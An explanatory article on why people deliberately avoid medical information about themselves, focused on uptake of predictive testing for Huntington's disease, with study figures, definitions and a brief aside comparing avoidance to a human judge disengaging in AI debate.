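# Deliberate avoidance of personal medical information

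## What deliberate avoidance of medical information is

Deliberate avoidance of medical information is the choice to prevent or delay learning something about one's own health that one knows is available and that might be unwelcome. A person can do this by declining a genetic test, putting off a doctor's visit about a lump, or never calling the clinic for a result. Economists, psychologists and information scientists study the behavior under the broader name "information avoidance", which also includes investors who stop checking their portfolios when the market falls and teachers who don't read their course ratings. The behavior puzzled economists because, on their standard account, information is valuable only if it improves a person's decisions. Free and accurate information can then at worst be useless, so outside strategic situations nobody should make an effort to avoid it.

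The best-known medical case is Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder. A healthy 25-year-old woman whose father has the disease can take a blood test that shows, with near certainty, whether she will get it too. Researchers identified the gene in 1993, and the test has been available all her life, but most people in her position have not taken it.

### Huntington's disease and its predictive test

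Everyone has two copies of the huntingtin gene (*HTT*), one from each parent. The gene contains a repeating sequence of three DNA letters, CAG, and too many repeats cause Huntington's disease. Unaffected people usually have about 18 to 20 repeats, within a range of 6 to 35, according to *Huntington's disease*, a primer for doctors (Massey and McLauchlan, 2024). The disease can occur at 36 repeats or more, and one long copy of the gene is enough to cause it. The father in the example almost certainly has one long copy and one ordinary one. He passed one of them to his daughter by chance, so her risk is 50%. Her brother's risk is also 50%, and his test result would not change hers.

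Symptoms typically start in middle age and worsen over the next 10 to 20 years. The most recognizable is chorea, an involuntary dance-like movement, but the disease also damages mood, judgment and memory. In more than 40% of carriers, psychiatric and cognitive symptoms appear before any movement problems. Speech and swallowing can fail later. Patients lose their jobs, often early, and eventually the ability to look after themselves. Life expectancy falls by 13.3 years on average. People with longer runs of repeats tend to fall ill earlier, and those with more than 60 usually do so before the age of 20. About 1 person in 8,000 in the UK has the disease. As of April 2024, no treatment slowed or prevented it, though Massey and McLauchlan reported optimism that one would arrive within five to ten years.

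A predictive test, taken before symptoms appear, shows whether a person carries a gene variant that causes a disease or raises its risk. For Huntington's disease, a laboratory counts the CAG repeats in a blood sample. In the UK, a clinical genetics service handles the request, usually over several appointments. A counselor explores what the person understands about the test, who could support them, and how they would cope with bad news, but does not recommend for or against testing. Guidelines advise against testing anyone under 18.

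Predictive testing for Huntington's disease gives an unusually firm result by the standards of genetic medicine. Ballard, Doheny and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive genetic testing for Huntington's disease*, followed nine people at 50% risk through the testing process in England and Wales, using recorded appointments, diaries and long interviews. They explain that people with 40 or more repeats will develop the disease, while people with 36 to 39 may escape it, which geneticists call reduced penetrance. A count in the ordinary range means that the person did not inherit the disease. No count shows what year symptoms will begin or how severe they will be. The age of onset varies widely, with a mean of around 40.

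The result can also affect relatives and insurance. If the grandchild of an affected person tests positive, this shows that the parent in between also carries the long copy, even if that parent had chosen not to find out. British insurers may ask for the result of a predictive Huntington's test if a customer wants more than £500,000 of cover.

Staying untested also doesn't spare anyone all the bad news. Dee, one of the nine people in the study by Ballard and colleagues, told her clinic that whenever she dropped something or tripped, she wondered whether the disease had started. The 25-year-old in the example already knows about her father and her own 50% risk. She can still accept or decline a test that would change that figure to nearly 0 or nearly 100%. Fewer than a fifth of people at risk in the UK ask for the test, and Massey and McLauchlan attribute this mainly to the lack of a treatment.

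### Two definitions and an objection

Not everyone who goes without a medical test is avoiding it, so a definition has to distinguish those who are. In 2010, the psychologist Kate Sweeny and colleagues defined information avoidance as any behavior "designed to prevent or delay the acquisition of available ...". Offer, Oglanova and colleagues (2025) used the same wording in *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance*, a meta-analysis, which statistically pools earlier studies. The definition covers postponing as well as refusing information. Because the information need only be *potentially* unwanted, a person can avoid a result without knowing what it is, as people who avoid genetic test results usually do.

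The word "designed" makes avoidance a matter of purpose, which is hard to observe. Offer and colleagues counted five kinds of evidence: people's reports that they avoid information, their estimates of how likely they are to avoid it, staying away from doctors, refusing a test, and failing to return for a result. Some of these fit the definition better than others. For example, a man who refuses an HIV test because he took one last month is not avoiding information.

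Economists have defined avoidance more narrowly. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017), in *Information Avoidance*, reserve the term "active information avoidance" for cases in which a person knows that the information exists and either has free access to it or would turn it down even if it were free.

The condition about cost is needed because a person who skips an expensive test may be saving money, may prefer not to know, or both. Some people may even use the price as an excuse, to themselves or to others, for a decision they made out of dread. Golman and colleagues therefore look for situations in which learning costs nothing or staying ignorant costs something. They describe an experiment by Ganguly and Tasoff in which some participants gave up $10 to avoid receiving the result of a herpes test, so they weren't trying to save money. Refusals of Huntington's testing are seldom so easy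 to interpret, because testing takes several appointments and a person who wants a large life insurance policy has a financial reason not to be tested. Golman and colleagues mention insurance rates as something a researcher must rule out before calling a refusal avoidance.

In practice, the two definitions differ less on awareness than they appear to. Sweeny and colleagues do not list awareness as a condition, but nobody can design her behavior to avoid a test she has never heard of. The definitions differ more over how hard the information is to get. Suppose the nearest genetics clinic is three hours away and the woman of 25 never goes. To apply the psychological definition, a researcher needs to know why she stays at home, whereas the economic definition requires knowing whether she would still stay at home if the clinic were next door. The economic test is more exact and therefore better,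 but researchers can rarely run it and usually have to rely on what people say they would do.

In another respect, the economists' notion is wider. Golman and colleagues include any mental process by which people escape the conclusions that an unbiased reading would lead them to, so they count someone who reads a report and then talks herself out of its conclusions as an avoider. Sweeny and colleagues define avoidance in terms of acquiring information, which she has already done. The definition at the head of this section takes awareness from the economists, and acquisition and delay from the psychologists.

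Hicks, McKenzie and colleagues, who are information scientists, object to the whole tradition in *Information avoidance* (2024), arguing that researchers have treated avoidance as a defect in the avoider. In their reading of the literature, writers blame avoidance on anxiety, loneliness, overconfidence or a lack of conscientiousness, and then dwell on the damage it does. They argue that this view rests on an assumption that information is true, relevant and good for the person who receives it. Often it is none of these things. Official advice can be out of date. An insurer or an employer can use a medical record against a patient. Where no treatment exists, more knowledge may not improve anyone's health, and a frightened person who limits what she takes in may be looking after herself sensibly.

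This objection is largely right about the literature. Offer and colleagues coded the stance of the reports they pooled and found that a fifth were purely descriptive, while the rest took a position on avoidance, typically a negative one. The objection is weaker against the definitions, because "potentially unwanted" does not imply that the person ought to want the information. Golman and colleagues write that avoidance is not always bad, that people at risk of a genetic disorder may live happily until symptoms appear, and that the distress a belief causes is a legitimate part of a person's welfare. The objection does apply to one part of their account, because saying that a person escapes the conclusions of an *unbiased* reading implies that the person reads with bias, which is a criticism.

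Hicks and colleagues offer a neutral replacement. They collected 36 terms from several disciplines and used them to define avoidance as practices that moderate a person's interaction with information. People do this by reducing its intensity, by restricting their engagement with it or their control over it, or by excluding it because it seems irrelevant, unreliable or badly timed. This definition carries no blame, but it is broad. It covers muting a social media account, settling for the first adequate search result and reading the news once a week, as well as refusing to learn whether one will die of Huntington's disease. Finding out how many people refuse that kind of knowledge, and why, requires a narrower term, which can be just as free of blame.

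### Behaviors that resemble avoidance

Many people lack medical information about themselves without having avoided it. Some do not know there is anything to learn. About 10% of positive diagnostic tests for Huntington's disease, which doctors order once symptoms have appeared, come from patients with no apparent family history. Massey and McLauchlan explain that the history is often missing because of adoption, estrangement, or a doctor's mistake in an earlier generation. These patients never had the chance to decline a predictive test. Other people know about a test and want it, but cannot pay for it, reach a clinic, or take time off work. Lack of access and avoidance look the same in a clinic's records, and both can apply to the same person.

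Inattention is harder to classify because people ignore information for different reasons. A busy person may leave a health leaflet unread because they have better uses for ten minutes. Economists call this rational inattention, and Golman and colleagues don't count it as avoidance, because reading takes time even when the leaflet is free. But people can also look away because of what they expect to see, and this kind of inattention belongs with deliberate avoidance. Golman and colleagues describe a 1967 experiment in which Brock and Balloun played recorded speeches under static that listeners could clear by repeatedly pressing a button. Smokers worked harder to hear a speech that denied a link between smoking and cancer than one that affirmed it, while nonsmokers did the reverse. Pressing the button took the same effort for both speeches, so saving effort does not explain the difference.

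Indecision also differs from avoidance, though a person may go years without a test because she has not made up her mind. Aaron, another of the nine people whom Ballard and colleagues followed, wrote in his diary that the two possible results sat on top of each other in his head, and that he was "completely ambivalent". He was still untested when he wrote that, but he had not chosen ignorance. If indecision goes on long enough, it has the same practical consequences as avoidance. The two still differ in what might help, since more time with a counselor may be useful to someone who is torn but not to someone who has decided.

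Psychologists use the term "blunting" for distracting oneself from a known threat. The 25-year-old woman blunts when she throws herself into her work to avoid thinking about her father. She can do this and still take the test, and she may do it even more in the weeks before the result. Distraction becomes avoidance only when it serves to keep new information away, for instance when she always finds something urgent to do on the day she had planned to call the clinic.

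Discounting is the most important of the behaviors closely related to avoidance. It means receiving unwelcome information and then giving it less weight than it deserves. A man who learns that he has 44 repeats and decides that the laboratory must have mixed up the samples is discounting. Golman and colleagues summarize a 1979 study by Lord, Ross and Lepper in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty each read two pieces of research, one suggesting that executions deter crime and one suggesting that they do not. Both groups judged the research against their own side to be weaker, and their views ended up further apart than before. An experiment by Peysakhovich and Karmarkar shows the same asymmetry in a task unrelated to politics. Participants named a price for a gamble that paid out if a red ball was drawn from an urn, knowing only the smallest and largest number of red balls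 it could hold. They offered more after learning that the minimum was higher than they had thought, but did not change their offers after learning that the maximum was lower.

Golman and colleagues classify such results as a form of avoidance, under the name biased interpretation, but there are good reasons to keep the two separate. Everyone in the death penalty study read both pieces of research, and nobody had the option of refusing one. The fact that people discount unwelcome evidence after seeing it doesn't show whether they would have declined to look. The remedies also differ. Showing a patient a result she is avoiding will inform her, though it overrides her choice. A patient who is discounting a result already has it, and she will probably discount a second copy too.

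### Four hard cases

Offer and colleagues open their article with James Watson, one of the discoverers of the double helix structure of DNA. In an interview, Watson recalled a visit around the fall of 2004 from Jonathan Rothberg, the founder of a sequencing company called 454, who wanted to make him the first person to have his genome sequenced. Watson agreed on condition that the company leave out one gene, *APOE*, because its ε4 variant raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. He reasoned that he would probably already be ill if he had two copies of the variant, but he worried that he might have one, and his grandmother had had the disease. In NPR's *Scientists See Upside And Downside Of Sequencing Their Own Genes*, he said that nothing could prevent Alzheimer's, "so why should you want to know?"

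This case clearly meets both definitions. Watson knew about the gene and could have received the result with the rest of his sequence, all of which he accepted. He cannot have disliked tests in general. According to a blog of the publisher PLOS, he said at a 2011 congress in Montreal that he had learned his body breaks down beta blockers slowly and had switched drugs because of it. He declined only the result he could not use, so he is a poor fit for the picture of the avoider as someone who cannot cope.

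Watson released his genome to a public database in 2008 with *APOE* missing. *The development of large-scale de-identified biomedical databases in the age of genomics* recounts that a statistical model later inferred the missing gene with high confidence. Neighboring stretches of DNA tend to be inherited together, so the letters on either side of a gap reveal much of what belongs in it. Strangers could then learn what Watson had asked not to know. This did not undo his avoidance, which depends on what he himself learned, but the gap in the data no longer protected him, and he would have had to refrain from asking.

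The *APOE* result Watson declined was also much less definite than a Huntington's result, because it would only have changed his estimated odds of developing Alzheimer's. *Now is the time* (2026), an article in favor of wider *APOE* testing, advises clinicians to stress that a carrier of ε4 will not inevitably develop the disease, and that only about 60% of people with it have the variant. Watson's argument that the result would be useless is also weaker now, at least for some patients. According to *Pharmacogenetics or predictive genetics* (2025), *APOE* type also bears on the risk of side effects in the brain from antibody drugs for Alzheimer's, so the result has a practical use for patients considering those drugs that it did not have for Watson.

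Many research volunteers give DNA and never ask what it contained. *Feasibility and acceptability of remote APOE-genotyping among research volunteers* (2025) describes a Dutch registry whose healthy volunteers mailed in swabs taken at home; a quarter of them carried one copy of ε4 and 2% carried two. If the researchers in a study like this do not give out individual results, a volunteer is not avoiding hers, since it is not available to her. If they do, but she has forgotten or never read that part of the consent form, she has made no choice. If she knows she could ask, thinks about it and prefers not to, she is avoiding the result just as Watson did, only without having to say so. *Healthcare Information Avoidance in the Context of Caring for a Child* (2025) calls avoidance through inaction passive avoidance, and notes that it is hard to identify without some insight into the person's motives.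 It still fits the phrase of Golman and colleagues, because by "active" they mean that the avoidance is a choice, and a person can choose not to ask. A researcher could not tell these volunteers apart from the study's files and would have to ask them, which would remind them of information they may have been trying to avoid.

It can be hard to tell whether someone who keeps postponing an appointment is avoiding information, because delay has many ordinary causes. Two of the nine people in the study by Ballard and colleagues had put off the test for a time. Aiden had gone to an earlier clinic appointment and decided he was not ready. He came back after watching his father decline over six months. Leah's partner and parents had persuaded her to live in what she called "responsible ignorance" and to find out in a few years, when she wanted children. Both delays were deliberate and fit the definition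 by Sweeny and colleagues. Leah's plan tied the test to the decision for which she would need it, and a person can reasonably see little point in knowing the result before then. But she wrote that in the meantime she had convinced herself she had the disease and would die at 40, and she came to think that simply knowing would have been healthier.

Postponing an appointment is avoidance, rather than ordinary delay, when the person does it in order not to know yet. If the result arrived in the mail, already paid for, someone who had only been busy would open the envelope, while Aiden, at the time of his first appointment, would presumably have left it sealed. All nine people in this study went on to take the test, so the study doesn't cover people who postpone it for life, who are probably the larger group.

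The last case is the person who takes a test and does not collect the result. This seems to be the clearest evidence of avoidance, since the person has already made the effort to be tested, but estimates of how common it is depend on the definition. Golman and colleagues report a survey by Sullivan, Lansky and Drake of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV. Of those who had taken an HIV test, 18% had not gone back for the result, and 23% of that group, or about 4% of everyone tested, said they had stayed away because they were afraid to get it. A researcher who counts every uncollected result as avoidance will report 18%, while one who requires a stated motive will report 4%. The true figure probably lies between them, since fear is hard to admit to an interviewer and some people may have given another reason, such as the long wait or the bus fare.

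### AI debate and its judges

The distinction between avoiding and discounting also matters for AI debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems on questions that their human supervisors cannot settle alone. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, in the hope that each will expose the other's errors, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides which answer is right. Researchers compare this with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge decides without hearing an opponent. Both procedures depend on the judge taking in the arguments. A human judge might feel threatened by one of the answers, for example because it implies that her profession is obsolete or that one of her political convictions is mistaken. If she skimmed that argument, skipped it or withdrew from the task, she would be disengaging, like someone who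 doesn't collect a test result. The debate would then give her only one side, and improving the argument she hadn't read would not help. Golman and colleagues cite research in which managers avoided hearing arguments against decisions they had provisionally made, which is closer to the judge's situation than anything in genetics. The blood test is a looser analogy, because a repeat count is a reliable fact about the woman herself that nobody has asked her to evaluate, whereas the judge has agreed to read arguments that may well be false.

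## How many people at risk of Huntington's disease decline the test

Before anyone could take a predictive test for Huntington's disease, most people at risk said they would want one. *Why Adults at Risk for Huntington's Disease Choose Not to Learn* (2019), a Georgetown University Medical Center press release, describes a study led by Karen Anderson, a psychiatrist at the university. She recalls that when researchers found the gene in 1993, she and her colleagues thought many people would take the test just to deal with the uncertainty. She estimates that only 10 to 15% of people who know they are at risk have done so, and that the share has hardly changed over time.

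Asking people about a hypothetical test turned out to be a poor guide to whether they would take a real one. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, note that uptake of genetic tests is typically quite a bit higher when researchers ask about a hypothetical test than when a real one is available. Saying yes to an interviewer does not commit a person to learning a result that she cannot then unlearn. Some families faced the real choice as early as 1986, when laboratories could offer linkage analysis, a less direct test that traced DNA markers near the gene through several relatives. Rensink, Schermer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring mutation carriers’ preferences regarding onset and progression of disease predictions*, cite studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which people who were considering a test changed their minds.

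### The UK count

The largest record of what people actually did comes from the UK. In *22 years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease*, Baig, Strong and colleagues (2016) analyzed anonymous data on completed predictive tests, which the UK Huntington's Prediction Consortium has collected since 1989. All 23 UK centers that offer the test take part. They completed 9,407 tests between 1993, when direct testing of the gene began, and 2014. About 90% of those tested were at 50% risk. Most of the others were at 25%, typically because a grandparent had the disease and the parent in between was untested.

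The median age at testing was 37, and slightly more women than men were tested. Among people at 50% risk, 44.9% had the long copy of the gene and 54.8% did not. Fewer than half had it because the 50% risk applies at birth, and people who are still healthy at 37 have not developed the early forms of the disease, so they are slightly less likely to have inherited it. From 2010 to 2014, 4.5% got an unclear result of 36 to 39 repeats, the range in which a carrier may or may not fall ill.

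An average of 535 adults at 50% risk took the test each year from 1994 to 1998. The average then fell to 362 a year, presumably because the first years included people who had been waiting for the test. The centers recorded people's reasons in about half of all cases, and people could give more than one. The most common reason was reducing uncertainty (70.5%), followed by planning for the future (57.7%), informing relatives (38.3%) and decisions about having children (23.0%). Only 9.6% mentioned the hope of future treatments.

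Baig and colleagues estimate that 17.4% of UK adults at 50% risk took the test between 1994 and 2014 (95% confidence interval 16.9 to 18.0%). They could count the tests, but they had to estimate how many people could have taken one because the UK has no complete register of Huntington's families.

### How the 17.4% is calculated

The method comes from Tassicker, Teltscher and colleagues (2009), in *Problems assessing uptake of Huntington disease predictive testing and a proposed solution*, who developed it for the Australian state of Victoria. The formula itself is short:

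Uptake (%) = (T ÷ D) × 100

T is the number of tests that adults at 50% risk completed during the period. D is the number of people who were eligible at any time in that period, including those who became eligible after it began, for example because a parent received a diagnosis.

For T, Baig and colleagues started from about 8,100 recorded tests. Because 26 of the centers' 483 yearly reports were missing, they estimated the missing numbers statistically, which brought the total to 8,382. The total in their flow chart is 8,442, which would change the result by about a tenth of a percentage point.

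They calculated D from a prevalence of 12.3 per 100,000 adults. The UK had about 45 million adults in the mid-1990s, which implies roughly 5,500 patients. Tassicker and colleagues found 4.2 people at 50% risk for every patient, so about 23,000 people were eligible at the start.

The number who joined later depends on how long patients live with the disease, which Baig and colleagues put at 18.8 years. If the total number of patients stays steady, about one in 18.8 dies each year and is replaced by a newly diagnosed patient. This gives about 290 new patients a year and, at 4.2 relatives each, some 1,240 people newly at risk, or 26,000 over 21 years. D is then about 49,000, and 8,382 divided by 49,000 is about 17%. The step from disease duration to the number of people newly at risk is inferred from the inputs that Baig and colleagues list. This calculation also uses a rounded, constant population,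 whereas they used population estimates for each year and got 17.4%.

The confidence interval is too narrow because it reflects only chance variation in the number of tests. D is a larger source of uncertainty. Two studies of British general practice records put the prevalence of Huntington's disease at 5.96 and 12.3 per 100,000. Baig and colleagues preferred the higher figure partly because it covers people over 20, while the lower one includes children, who rarely have the disease. Halving the prevalence doubles the estimated uptake. With a prevalence of 8 per 100,000, their estimate rises to 26.8%. With 13 per 100,000 and five at-risk relatives per patient, it falls to 13.7%. A range of about 14 to 27% therefore reflects what researchers know better than 16.9 to 18.0% does.

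The share of people at risk who eventually take the test is probably higher than 17.4%, because D includes people who may take it later. For example, a woman who turned 18 in 2013 is already in D, but if she waits until the median age of 37, she will take the test in 2032.

### Why published rates run from 5% to 45%

Baig and colleagues compared their estimate with those from other populations, and the results differ widely.

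| Population | Period | Completed tests | Reported uptake | Who counted as at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1993–1999 | 409 | 5% | Fixed number |
| Greece | 1995–2008 | 256 | 8.6% | Fixed number |
| Montreal | 1994–2008 | 135 | 9.2% | Fixed number |
| Northern Ireland | 1990–2009 | 212 | 12.3–14.6% | Growing number (Tassicker formula) |
| Victoria, Australia | 1996–2003 | 333 | 15.4% | Growing number (Tassicker formula) |
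| UK | 1994–2014 | 8,382 | 17.4% | Growing number (Tassicker formula) |
| UK, earlier study | 1987–1997 | 2,722 | 18% | Fixed number |
| Canada | 1987–2000 | 1,061 | 18% | Fixed number |
| Netherlands | 1987–1997 | 752 | 24% | People on a register |
| Slovenia | 1997–2007 | 68 | 44.7% | People in registers and medical records |

The most common error in estimates of test uptake is to count tests over ten years or more but divide by the number of people at risk at a single moment, which leaves out everyone who joined the at-risk group later. Tassicker and colleagues found this error in their own service's figures. The usual method gave an uptake of 35%, much higher than local family trees suggested. The corrected figure for Victoria is 15.4%.

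The Slovenian figure has a different flaw. It probably leaves out many of the people who decline, because the researchers counted as at risk only those they found in registers and medical records, where families who avoid doctors are the least likely to appear. The researchers also included tests on people whose risk was below 50%.

The earlier UK study reported uptake of 18% after only four full years of direct testing, but it assumed a prevalence of 7.5 per 100,000 and a fixed number of people at risk, both of which inflate its estimate of uptake. Its closeness to 17.4% may be a coincidence and does not mean that uptake stayed the same for two decades.

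Baig and colleagues mistakenly list the older assumption of five at-risk relatives per patient among the causes of overestimates. A higher ratio enlarges the denominator and so lowers the estimated uptake. In their own recalculation, it reduces the UK figure from 17.4% to 14.5%. The French figure of 5% also remains unexplained, since the fault they identify in that study would have raised its estimate. It may reflect the short study period or a real difference in demand or access. In the three populations where researchers used the Tassicker formula, however, the estimates all lie between 12% and 18%.

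### Why "untested" does not mean "avoiding"

More than 80% of UK adults at 50% risk had not taken the test by 2014. This figure is an upper limit on deliberate avoidance. The Consortium's files cover only completed tests, so they don't record why other people weren't tested.

Some of those people do not know they are at risk, because they have not heard of a relative's diagnosis or the relative never received one. *Significant underascertainment in Huntington’s disease* compares the number of people expected to have symptoms, given how common long repeats are in the population, with the number diagnosed. HDBuzz, a news site where scientists explain Huntington's research, says the work aims to find out how many people have the disease without a diagnosis. The children of undiagnosed patients should count as at risk. Adding them to D would lower the estimated uptake, even though none of them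 would be deliberately avoiding the test.

Other people at risk cannot easily get the test. HDBuzz's *Is access to predictive genetic testing for Huntington's disease a problem?* reports on research from British Columbia, where people usually have to visit a specialist clinic in person several times. Baig and colleagues expect distance to matter less in the UK, which has 23 centers.

The untested also include people who are still deciding and older people who have little to learn from the test, because someone who reaches their late 60s without symptoms is unlikely to carry the mutation. Offer and colleagues' pooled estimate of avoidance for Huntington's disease, about 40%, is only half the share of at-risk people who are untested. To measure deliberate avoidance more accurately, researchers need to study people who know their risk, see specialists regularly, and still do not take the test.

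### The PHAROS study

Oster and colleagues had data from the Prospective Huntington At Risk Observational Study (PHAROS), which followed 1,001 people in the United States and Canada between 1999 and 2010. All had a parent or other first-degree relative with the disease, knew about their risk, and had chosen not to take the test. Roughly every nine months, they visited one of about 40 research sites, where they answered questionnaires and had a neurological examination. The examiners, who did not know who carried the gene, scored each person's movement problems and rated their own confidence that the person had the disease, from 0 for no abnormalities to 4 for at least 99% confidence. The participants did not learn these ratings. They also gave blood for genetic research on the understanding that nobody, themselves included, would learn individual results.

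Over ten years, about 7% of the at-risk participants took a predictive test outside the study, and about 5% took it before showing any signs of the disease. Cost can explain only part of this low uptake. The laboratory charged $200 to $300, and visits to a neurologist and a counselor perhaps doubled the total. Insurance would have covered the test, but many people paid for it themselves, probably to keep the result private.

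People were more likely to take the test as their risk rose. Testing was most common among those whom the examiner had given a 4, and a rise in the rating between visits often came before a test. Growing older without symptoms lowers the risk, but it did not prompt people to get tested. Among participants who acknowledged having symptoms, 30% had taken the test. In a separate study, COHORT, 75% of untested people who noticed symptoms went on to take it. This pattern is puzzling if people take the test to learn something, since those with obvious symptoms have the least to learn. One explanation, from Oster and colleagues, is that many people whom a neurologist would regard as almost certain carriers did not think of themselves that way.

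At each visit, participants estimated their own chance of carrying the gene on a scale from 0 to 100. Those with few signs said about 40% on average, not far below the correct figure of 50%. As the signs mounted and the actual chance approached 100%, the average estimate rose only slightly, reaching 52% among people with a rating of 4. In that group, 11% said there was no chance that they carried the gene. Overall, an increase of 10 percentage points in actual risk went with an increase of about 1 point in perceived risk.

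The tendency of many people to answer "50" when they have no idea does not account for the pattern. Without those answers, the averages were 37% in the lowest-risk groups and 52% in the highest. Oster and colleagues argue that confusion caused by the disease is also an unlikely explanation, because people with mild signs also failed to revise their estimates, and confusion should not lead people to guess too low so consistently.

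Huntington's disease can also make patients unaware of their own symptoms, a condition known as anosognosia. A man who doesn't notice his hands moving has no new evidence about his risk, so his estimate of 50% is not wishful thinking. Oster and colleagues partly allowed for this when they compared perceived with actual risk, by adjusting for how often people notice symptoms. But they took that rate from people who already knew they carried the gene and so had good reason to watch for symptoms. The adjustment may therefore be too small. The gap between 52% and 99% shows how far people's beliefs were from a neurologist's judgment, but part of it may come from symptoms people never noticed rather than symptoms they discounted.

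Participants' life choices are harder to attribute to unnoticed symptoms. Oster and colleagues compared people who were certain they carried the gene with people who were certain they did not, and found differences in five of eight kinds of life event. Those who knew they carried the gene were more than twice as likely to retire, and were also more likely to divorce, make major financial changes or change their recreation. They were more likely to become pregnant (or have a pregnant partner) too, perhaps because people who expect a shorter life have children sooner, though this result depends on very few cases.

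If people acted on their actual odds, the behavior of those at 50% risk should fall between that of people who know they have the gene and people who know they don't. For instance, if learning that one has the gene led an extra 20% of people to have a child, a 50% risk should lead an extra 10% to do so. Instead, untested people behaved like those who knew they were free of the gene. Even among those with a better than 90% chance of carrying it, only retirement showed some sign of a shift. Oster and colleagues attribute this to optimal expectations, a model in which untested people can hold comforting beliefs but make some bad decisions as a result.

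A less striking explanation is that retiring early or rearranging one's finances is a big step, which a person may reasonably put off until she is sure. Oster and colleagues accept that a standard model could produce the same behavior under plausible assumptions, though they find those assumptions at odds with intuition and survey data. Their stronger evidence against the model is the skewed beliefs and the tests that people take to confirm what their symptoms already show. The groups are also hard to compare because many of the people who were certain of their status had chosen to take the test and may have differed from the rest beforehand.

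### The selection problem

PHAROS, a study of why people do not take the test, enrolled only people who had not already taken it. Its participants may therefore have been unusually reluctant to be tested.

Oster and colleagues reply that too few people take the test for this to matter much. By their figures, only 5 to 10% of people at risk ever take it before symptoms appear, so a sample that excludes early takers still represents the great majority. The testing rate in PHAROS was also close to the rates they cite for people at risk in general. The results were virtually the same when they looked only at participants who joined before age 45. They add that research volunteers have probably thought about their risk more than most people, which should make their beliefs more accurate.

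This reply is convincing for the findings on beliefs and life choices, which are meant to describe untested people, but less so for the 7%. Demand at UK clinics was highest in the first five years, and PHAROS began enrolling only in 1999, when many of the people most eager for an answer would already have had one. The 7% is best read as the share of people who took the test after first holding back. Comparing it with the UK's 17.4% would make Americans and Canadians look more reluctant than they may be.

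### The reasons people give

Anderson and colleagues examined why 733 PHAROS participants did not want to know. According to Georgetown University Medical Center, two reasons stood out: participants felt that no effective cure or treatment existed, and they could not undo the knowledge once they had it.

Participants who cited "no treatment" presumably meant that they could do nothing about the disease itself. The result would still have been useful, since people in PHAROS who knew they carried the gene made different decisions about work, money and family, and a drug for the movement symptoms was already available. Participants were optimistic that a treatment would ease or postpone the disease within ten years, though less sure that anything would prevent it. That belief makes waiting attractive, because a person can still take the test later and learning the result is irreversible.

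If people decline the test mainly because there is no treatment, an effective drug should lead many of them to get tested. If they mainly fear knowledge that they cannot undo, a drug will increase testing only to the extent that it makes a bad result easier to live with. People's stated reasons are a rough guide to which motive is stronger, because "there is no cure" is also an easy answer for a frightened person to give a researcher.

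### Whether a treatment would change the numbers

Regulators are now considering the first drug that might slow the disease. AMT-130, a gene therapy from the company uniQure, is designed to lower production of the huntingtin protein. A surgeon delivers it directly into the brain in a single operation. On September 2, 2026, uniQure (2026) announced that it had applied for approval in the United States and the UK. HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration accepted the application in November 2026 and aims to decide by May 1, 2027. Acceptance allows the formal review to begin and does not mean that the agency believes the drug works.

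The four-year data on AMT-130 are mixed. HDBuzz's *AMT-130 at Four Years* reports that 12 patients on the high dose declined an estimated 44% more slowly on the main scale than similar untreated people, but the difference was not statistically significant. On a separate measure of everyday functioning, uniQure (2026) reported 61% slowing, with a nominal p-value of 0.008. The company argues that the 44% is probably too low, because data were missing from the comparison group and its healthier members were more likely to remain in it. Because that group came from an observational study and was not randomly assigned, other differences between the groups could also have affected the result in either direction. uniQure plans a larger trial of about 200 people and expects to start screening before the end of 2026.

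Approval would weaken the argument that nothing can be done, though perhaps less so for people without symptoms. The first trial participants had early-stage disease, so a healthy 25-year-old carrier might not qualify for the brain surgery. She would still have a new reason to know her status, because it would help her doctors catch the first symptoms in time to treat her. People may also feel pressure to take the test in order to join a clinical trial. Anderson warned in 2019 that trials in people without symptoms require a gene test, and that they could lead people who had declined it for years to take it against their own interest.

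Before the AMT-130 results, the Huntington Society of Canada's *HD Predictive Testing Survey* (2022) invited people affected by the disease to take part in a study of whether trial results would change their decision about testing. Such a survey has the same weakness as those done before the test existed, because people must predict a choice they do not yet face. A count of actual test requests since September 2025, when uniQure announced its encouraging three-year results, would be better evidence. HDBuzz's report on the application does not give one, so it is too early to say that the prospect of a treatment has led more people to request the test.

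### Whether carriers want to know when symptoms will start

Researchers are working on tests that would predict the start of symptoms more accurately than the repeat count does. Rensink and colleagues asked 25 people in the Netherlands whether they would want such a prediction. All of them knew they carried a gene for an inherited brain disease, but none had diagnosed symptoms. Fourteen had the gene for Huntington's disease, and the rest had genes for related conditions that damage balance and speech.

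Almost all of the Huntington's carriers welcomed the idea of predicting when their symptoms would start. Younger people wanted help with decisions about children and careers, and older people with decisions about retirement and the end of life. Some thought a predicted date would let them stop checking themselves for symptoms every time they dropped something. Participants were less enthusiastic about predictions of how the disease would progress, and four of the 25, including two Huntington's carriers, would refuse any prediction at all. One carrier of a related condition wanted to go on denying the disease at times to enjoy the present.

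These people had chosen to take a predictive test, so their choices are weak evidence about the majority who have not. NeurologyLive (2025) reports a similar tendency in an American survey, in which most people at risk would consider testing for other genes that modify the disease, especially those who had already taken the Huntington's test. Still, four refusals among people who had already chosen to take one test suggest that willingness to know depends on the information as well as on the person. James Watson likewise chose to learn the sequence of his whole genome except for one gene.

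Many of the carriers also wanted to limit how exact a prediction would be. Those over 40 mostly preferred a window of one or two years. Younger carriers generally wanted two to five years, and some found anything narrower too confronting. One Huntington's carrier under 40 would have been glad to hear that symptoms would start between 75 and 80, but did not want to be told 80 or 81, for fear of dreading that age.

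## Avoidance in other diseases and when real results are on offer

Huntington's disease is an extreme case, because the test is nearly certain and no approved treatment slows the disease. To find out how common avoidance is across diseases, Offer and colleagues searched three research databases in March 2024 for studies of people who avoid medical information. They accepted studies from any country and year that were in English and dealt with a real disease. Their meta-analysis pools 92 studies and six datasets from a US national health survey, with 564,497 participants in 25 countries.

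They estimate that about 30% of participants avoided information or were likely to avoid it. The rates differ by disease:

| Disease | Estimated avoidance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.3% | 12.8–35.7% |
| Cancer | 29.1% | 23.3–34.8% |
| HIV | 31.7% | 24.6–38.9% |
| Huntington's disease | 40.4% | 26.0–54.8% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 41.3% | 1.8–80.7% |
| All estimates pooled | 30.3% | 26.5–34.1% |

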